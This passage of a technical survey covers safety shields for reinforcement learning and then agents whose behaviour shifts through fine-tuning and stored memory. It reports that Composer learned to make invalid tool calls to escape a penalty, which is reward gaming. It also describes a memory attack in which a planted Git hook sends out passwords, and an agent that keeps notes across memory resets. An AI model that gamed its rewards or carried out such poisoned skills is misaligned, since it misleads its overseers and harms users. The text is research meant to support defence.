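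Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk rules were to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

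## Shields that keep any policy safe

An update gate has to prove a property of the whole policy each time the learner changes it. A shield checks only the action the agent is about to take, and replaces that action if it could make an accident unavoidable. The proof behind a shield allows the learner to propose any action at any time. If the environment and the shield together are safe under this assumption, they are safe with every learning rule, so nobody has to work out which policies are reachable.

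With a shield, the invariant of the joint system is a set of environment states, with no condition on the parameters, the optimiser state or the stored data, provided the learner cannot tamper with the shield. An update in the middle of a run therefore needs no extra proof. Random exploration, which *SafeAdapt*'s certificate did not cover, also goes through the shield.

### Building a shield for a finite MDP

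The designer first computes W, the set of states from which an agent can avoid harm for certain.

1. Let W contain every state that is not itself unsafe.
2. Remove each state in which every action has some chance of leading out of W.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing.

In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions whose possible next states are all in W. Every state in W has at least one such action, so an agent that starts in W never leaves it. The computation depends on which moves are possible, but not on their probabilities.

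For example, suppose a cart rolls towards the end of a ten-cell track at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. Braking lowers the speed by 1, unless the cart has already stopped. Coasting keeps the speed the same, but with a 1% chance that a gust of wind raises it by 1, up to the maximum of 3. The cart then moves at its new speed, and it must not run off the end. The first round removes three states: speed 2 with no free cells ahead, and speed 3 with none or one. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking there leads to speed 2 with none, and the third round removes nothing.

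| Speed | Free cells needed to be in W | Free cells needed to coast | The same, without gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

At speed 2, the 1% gust doubles the room that the cart needs before it may coast.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought this construction to reinforcement learning. Their shields can also enforce rules that depend on the past, by adding a memory to the state. In one example, a tank holds up to 100 litres, and its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield never opens the valve above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. It never closes the valve below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain before the valve may reopen. The tank and its rules together have 602 states. Computing the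 shields for the tank, two grid worlds and a simulated car took at most 2 seconds each.

A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards. If the designer of a correcting shield credits the reward to the action the agent proposed, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training.

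### When some risk is acceptable

If the specification forbids all risk and the model is exact, a shield designed without considering the learner never interferes with a perfectly safe policy. From any state outside W, every policy has some chance of causing harm, so a perfectly safe policy never takes an action that could lead outside W.

This changes once the specification allows a small probability of harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit on that probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that takes it in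 both rooms always causes harm. When the agent chooses the fatal action in room 1, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2.

A shield can still guarantee the limit by deciding in advance which room's risk to allow. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually, adding choices that the agent has tried and checking each time that the total risk stays within the limit. In a small corridor with a pit, one agent had a 12.5% chance of falling in, already within the limit of 20%. The shield that forbids all risk allowed only 2% of the agent's actions, while the one built gradually allowed 94%.

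If these additions are made only between runs, each run is within the limit. But a shield that changes during a run can accept the fatal action in room 1 when the coin sends the agent there, and the one in room 2 when it sends the agent there instead. Each of the two resulting shields is safe by itself, but the agent now causes harm whichever way the coin lands.

An older kind of shield blocks any action that raises the risk too much in a single step, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk. In a power-management test with a limit of 1%, one version allowed every action and left the probability of failure at 48%.

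### Several models, each with its own proof

All these guarantees depend on the environment model. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) replace the single model with a set of candidates, each with a controller and a computer-checked proof that the controller keeps the system safe under that model. They write the models in a logic for systems that combine software steps with continuous motion. From each model, a tool derives one runtime check that an action obeys the verified controller and another that the observed motion fits the model's equations.

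The candidates come from verification-preserving model updates, which turn a model and its proof into a new model with a new proof. One such update adds a disturbance to the equations, widens the controller's safety margins to match and repairs the proof. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and requires the controller to avoid the whole circle. Fulton and Platzer recommend running these updates at design time, because recomputing proofs is slow. At runtime, the agent then does the following at each step:

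1. Discard every model that the last observed motion contradicts.
2. Choose an action that the proofs for all the remaining models permit.

The restrictions loosen as observations rule out wrong models. If one of the candidates is accurate, no observation can contradict it, so it always remains in the set and every action the agent takes is safe under it. The agent can rule out wrong models faster by preferring safe actions that would tell the models apart.

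In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. The method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method with a single model had 204.

The theorem also requires an action that is safe under every remaining model. If a pedestrian might step left under one model and right under another, there may be no such action. The guarantee also no longer holds if the environment later behaves like a model the agent has discarded. Fulton and Platzer handle this case when the changes come at known points. In their second test, a car passes an intersection and then a crosswalk, and the agent restores the full set of models in between.

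### Bounds that tighten with experience

A finite list of models suits a question such as whether an obstacle moves, but not a braking force that could take any value in a range. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a single safety proof that covers every value in the range, leaving the bounds as symbols that measurements later replace with numbers. A train moving at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop if its brakes are known only to deliver at least 0.5 m/s², but 250 metres if the known minimum is 0.8 m/s². As the bound improves, the shield lets the train accelerate closer to its stopping point.

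A tighter bound may only enlarge the invariant, so any state that counted as safe before the new information still counts as safe afterward. The same condition ensures that a certificate stays valid when the policy is updated, but here it applies to updates to the shield's information about the world.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The shield deducts that chance from a fixed safety budget. Averaging several measurements makes a bound tighter without raising its chance of being wrong. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the bound may be wrong once in a million times, one measurement needs a margin of 0.48, while the average of 25 needs only 0.095. The agent can learn when to use the budget and how many measurements to average, but it must decide before seeing their values, since it could otherwise keep only the favourable ones. The theorem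 guarantees that, with a budget of ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε for any agent, whether or not it learns. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving and the shield keeps using the last ones.

The table compares agents with no shield, with a fixed-bound shield, and with an adaptive shield. The figures are averages over three training runs, and higher returns are better. Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed.

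| Task | Return, no shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going back and forth over a hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on unfamiliar tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on unfamiliar tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
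| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The benefit of adaptation is clearest with the robot. It never learned to cross the river with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the water, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

Shielding added less than 15% to the training time. The designs required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour. The simulators satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes helps check the proofs and the software, but it isn't evidence that real trains or aircraft satisfy those assumptions.

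### Learning the model from scratch

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, by Wang and Zhu, presents VELM, a system that searches for formulas that fit the agent's recorded experience instead of requiring equations from an expert. The formulas are built from arithmetic, sines and cosines. VELM adds an error margin as large as the formulas' largest error on that data, so the model predicts a range of next states. Formulas like these are much easier to verify over a long run than a neural network model.

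VELM trains a simple controller to imitate the agent's neural network policy, which it doesn't try to verify. The simple controller has a separate linear rule for each time step, and VELM adjusts it until a verifier can prove it safe in the learned model. The proof produces a set of states that the simple controller may visit at each step. The shield accepts the network's action if every predicted next state is in the set for the next step or any earlier step. Otherwise, it uses the simple controller's action. Each new shield takes effect at the start of an episode, so it doesn't start from a state reached under the old one.

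In ten simulated tasks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that plans only a few steps ahead with a neural model. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, VELM overrode the agent 12% of the time and SPICE 81%. VELM's rewards were close to those of an unshielded learner on every task except a model of a molecular network, where the shield intervened 49% of the time. Building shields took about 28% of the running time.

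VELM's guarantee is probabilistic and doesn't cover the first policy, which runs without a shield because there is no model yet. After that, if the true next state falls outside the predicted range with probability at most δ at each step, the agent is still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.1%, this bound is 82% after 200 steps and 37% after 1,000. VELM also has no independent way to establish δ. Its error margin comes from states that earlier policies visited, and an improving policy tends to visit new ones.

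### What a shield has to know

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that it needs a model, but they argue that this is unavoidable. If the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to specify how. They add that the model can be very coarse, since it has to include only what matters for safety. For example, the model for the tank's shield leaves out the heater whose energy use the agent is learning to reduce.

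Other researchers try to make models easier to obtain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates them automatically from grid-world simulators, which helps only where a simulator already exists. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from experience and by default rebuilds a pessimistic shield every 1,000 episodes. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do without a complete model and train a critic to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. Training became considerably safer in their navigation tests, but the critic's estimates do not prove that a sequence is safe.

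Partial observation makes a shield stricter. If the cart moves at speed 1 and its sensor cannot distinguish two free cells from four, the shield must forbid coasting, even though coasting would be safe with four. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tracks the set of states the agent could be in and allows an action only if it is acceptable for the whole set. This avoids the undecidable threshold questions because the probabilities within the set don't matter. But n hidden states have up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. To limit the computation, *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) computes a large safe region within W instead of all of W, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) splits the problem into smaller models and computes a region for each. Both methods can make the shield forbid safe actions.

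A shield can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after finitely many steps in something the shield can observe. Adding memory to the state lets a shield enforce rules about timing and order, as in the tank example, but it does not help with harms that nobody can define in terms of the recorded state, such as giving a patient advice that is misleading in context.

### Safe agents that fail at their task

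A cart that always brakes satisfies its shield but makes no progress. The high-gain learner is a less obvious example. Its environment obeys x′ = 1.5x + u, where u is the action −θx, and a shield can keep |x| at most 10 by replacing any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Starting from x = 10 and θ = 0.6, x goes to 9, then to −10, and then alternates between 10 and −10 forever. The shield keeps x within the limit, but the gain rises by 10 at every step and the learner gets steadily worse. The proof for projecting the gain onto the range from 0.6 to 2.4 used facts about the policy, so it could show that x stays within the same limit and also goes to zero.

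The choice of replacement action can matter a lot here. If the shield uses u = −1.5x whenever it intervenes, x reaches zero at the second step and stays there, even though the gain is 18.7 by then.

Some results partly address the worry about performance. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield and an MDP together form another MDP, so a learner that converges to the best policy in ordinary MDPs also converges to the best one the shield allows. This holds only if the learner observes any memory the shield keeps and the shield's rule for replacing actions doesn't change over time. In their experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. The method in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* builds the goal into the safe region, keeping the agent where it can still reach the goal with probability 1. An agent that keeps trying every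 allowed action at random will then eventually reach the goal, but a learner can still fail to reach it by settling on standing still.

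## Language-model agents that learn through weights and stored text

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called the harness, which shows the model text, carries out the actions it chooses and keeps files between tasks. The agent can learn through fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, or by writing notes and reusable procedures ("skills") that it rereads later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, covers both with a single update rule. In the notation of the joint system, it is

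(θ′, D′) = U(θ, D, e)

where θ is the weights, D is everything the harness keeps, including the current conversation, and e is the latest experience. With frozen weights, θ′ = θ and all the learning happens in D.

Freezing the weights therefore doesn't freeze the policy. The benchmark's paper writes out the joint process for this case. If s is the state of the environment, the probability of moving from (s, D) to (s′, D′) is

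Σ π_θ(a | D) P(s′ | s, a) Ω(o | s′, a) Pr(D′ | D, a, o)

summed over all actions a and observations o, where Ω gives the probabilities of what the agent observes. This is the joint step T again, with text as the part that learns. Clearing D may not erase everything the agent has written, because records in outside applications belong to s. An agent that leaves itself a message in a shared spreadsheet can still find it after a memory reset.

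### Counting the policies in a text memory

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a memory of n tokens has Vⁿ possible contents. If V is 100,000, a 20-token note, about one sentence, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible contents.

Many of these contents are gibberish, and many others would lead to the same behaviour, so Vⁿ overstates the number of policies, but the number is still huge. Suppose each note uses 20 tokens and specifies which of two actions the agent should take in a different situation. A file of 25,000 tokens holds 1,250 such notes. If the model follows its notes, the file can produce 2¹²⁵⁰ different policies, or about 10³⁷⁶. A user who can dictate what the agent saves can make any of these policies reachable.

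Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a system in which one memory holds up to about 25,000 tokens, a store holds 2,000 memories, and a session can use eight stores, for a total of about 400 million tokens. An agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 46 days to fill them, so the limit has no practical effect for most deployments.

Memory is unbounded in the stricter sense if the agent can always obtain more storage. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, but it can work through a large store piece by piece. If the model can also follow a table of instructions without error, the agent can act as a Turing machine, and the earlier undecidability results apply. A cap on storage avoids undecidability if the environment is also finite, but a cap of 400 million tokens still leaves far too many joint states to search.

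### How much behaviour changes through memory alone

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested frozen models on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. Each agent started with an empty memory and could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted every task four times, with a different conversation each time. After each attempt, some agents learned only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct sequence of actions if they had failed. The agent then wrote a rule for later use. In a second experiment, each model could read the other's finished memory but not add to it.

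| Model | Memory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Learned from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Learned from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Learned from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

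On the first attempt, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with an empty memory and 6 with no memory, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fourth attempt, the agent that learned from corrections solved 23. Since the weights never changed, the improvement must have come from the stored text.

The agents met the same tasks repeatedly and always received correct feedback, so the results show learning about recurring situations under good conditions. Each condition ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The exchange of memories is the most important result for verification, because it shows that a model's reachable policies include those it gets from text that another model wrote. If agents share a store, studying a model's own learning rule is not enough.

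The harness also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Continual Learning Exam* ran six models with frozen weights in two different harnesses. When the agents could revise failed work, they completed 28.2% of the assignments on average in one harness and 16.8% in the other. The benchmark did not include a run that reset the memory before every task, so it can't show how much of this difference comes from retained knowledge.

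### Safety after harmless updates

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Tests of this training usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model or agent carries out. Several groups have measured this rate before and after updates that contained nothing harmful.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on 100 ordinary instructions and answers. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) froze the weights of seven models and let agents collect memories from harmless web and household tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined self-training, memory, tools and workflows. The tests of harmful behaviour differ, so only figures in the same row below can be compared.

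| Harmless update | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| Memories of web tasks | GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Memories of web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |
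| Memories of household tasks | GPT-4o | 21.2% | 29.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Memories of software repairs | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 20.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Workflow optimised for coding | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4% | 83.1% | Shao and colleagues |

The fine-tuning had large effects, but it also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test by 14 percentage points, which a careful developer would notice. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, attack success against Llama was only 2.4% after 100 examples, though it rose to 44.8% after 5,000. Training on only ten examples of refusals brought attack success back to 0% after the 100-example update. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much larger ones are as fragile.

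The changes from memory were smaller, but they appeared in all seven models. To test whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with equally long descriptions of the agent's instructions. Attacks on GPT-4o in the web tasks then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 51% with memories in the same experiment. Safety did not recover in runs of up to 800 steps. Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem but also made agents refuse harmless ones.

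Part of the increase reflects greater skill. In some cases the agent had failed to carry out a harmful request only because it got the output format wrong, and the memories corrected the format. This was the main cause in 26.5% of the GPT-4o household cases that Zhao and colleagues inspected, and in 38.9% of those for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Greater skill can't explain all of the increase, because the share of harmful coding requests that the agent refused also fell in the software-repair experiment, from 99.4% to 54.4%.

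Shao and colleagues also found that safety can fall suddenly. A simulated service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the experience. By round 60 it was giving refunds it should have refused. A test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong with its memory.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules lowered attack success from 20.6% to 13.1%. In a model that had trained itself on tasks it generated, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the share before self-training.

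### Deliberate attacks on memory

An attacker can exploit the same learning process. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to install a Git hook and save it as the standard convention. A Git hook is a script that runs automatically when someone uses the version-control program Git, and this one sends files containing passwords and other settings to an outside address. When someone later makes an innocent request for the standard hooks, the agent installs the harmful one.

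Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the same underlying model. In each run, they gave the agent nine malicious tasks mixed with nine harmless ones, cleared everything except its saved skills, and then gave it three more harmless tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks.

Their defence checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it reuses them. A language model marks unsafe passages, and an editor can delete or narrow text but not add any. On one agent, this reduced harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the result does not bound what a different attacker could achieve.

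Filtering out malicious material is less effective against updates that seem harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that ordinary training examples that weaken safety can pass filters designed to catch toxic ones.

### Which certificates carry over

Bounds on an agent's weights do not restrict its text memory. Freezing the weights shrinks the safe region of parameter space to a single point, the tightest bound possible, but the agents of Zhao and colleagues still became less safe while their weights were frozen. A certificate for these agents would have to cover every text the memory could contain, as well as the weights.

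No interval method can yet handle a model of this size end to end. A language model has many layers, and it feeds each token it produces back in as input, so an answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 passes through the network. The certified language experiments described earlier changed only a small classifier on top of a frozen model.

Restricting the form of what the agent learns is more promising. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents an agent with a frozen model and a small trainable part that chooses among a fixed set of written instructions, such as different strategies for a task. The agent draws one instruction at random for each task, and learning changes only the probabilities. If every instruction has an accident rate below 1% on some distribution of tasks, so does every policy this part can learn, because its accident rate is a weighted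 average of theirs. With ten instructions, running each on 528 trial tasks without an accident would establish with 95% confidence that all ten rates are below 1%. The argument requires each task to start afresh and be drawn from the same distribution. It also requires that nothing else in the agent can change, so it doesn't cover Sengupta's full design, in which the agent can also edit its prompts, tools and memory.

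Some invariants can be proved without analysing the model. If the file system rejects every write to a store, the store's contents stay the same whatever the model outputs. Ordinary software can also guarantee that the agent saves notes only after a task ends, or that each note fits a fixed template. These guarantees cover the form and origin of the text, but they don't show that the model will act safely after reading it.

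Update gates apply directly to both weights and text, but they are usually tests. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) describes a gate in which a language model scores a proposed skill from 0 to 1 on two criteria, and both scores must exceed 0.5. The stricter gate in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) saves a lesson only after checking that it helps on other tasks, looking for cases where it fails, and retesting problems the agent could already solve.

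A lifetime error budget, as in the statistical gates described earlier, would give a stronger guarantee, but the testing it requires is poorly suited to memory. A company can run thousands of trial tasks for a new version of its model, but an agent may write a note after every task, and each note would need as many trials. Sengupta's design includes such a budget, but the live experiments left out the gate for changes to the harness because it took too long. Sengupta also leaves it as an open conjecture that the underlying guarantees still hold when the agent influences the data used to evaluate it.

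Shields depend least on how the agent learned. A rule that blocks connections to unapproved addresses holds for any weights and any notes, as long as the software enforces it correctly. To stop the Git hook, however, the rule has to cover the whole machine, because the hook runs later as a separate program. A shield could also cap the total refunds to each customer, but it can't prove that a particular refund is reasonable. Developers can test such actions by having a second language model judge them, but its judgment isn't a proof.

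### What developers do when a deployed agent changes

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, from live use. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of evaluations and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

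The process has produced unwanted behaviour. The developers at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed this second problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

The usual safeguards for memory are records and review. Anthropic's system saves every change as a permanent version, so developers can see what an agent wrote and restore earlier text. Developers can also make a store read-only. The documentation recommends this for material the agent doesn't need to change, because malicious text from a web page could otherwise end up in memory. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises memories. According to Anthropic's *New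 in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let these changes take effect automatically or review them first.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that production agents not modify their own weights. For skills, it recommends testing in isolation, version control, and human approval where mistakes would be serious, as in medicine or finance.

Restoring an agent's old memory brings back its old policy only if the weights are also the same. A new model may respond differently to notes that were harmless with the old one, so testing the new model with an empty memory does not cover the agents that customers run. If 1,000 customers each have their own memory, one change of weights creates 1,000 new combinations of weights and memory.
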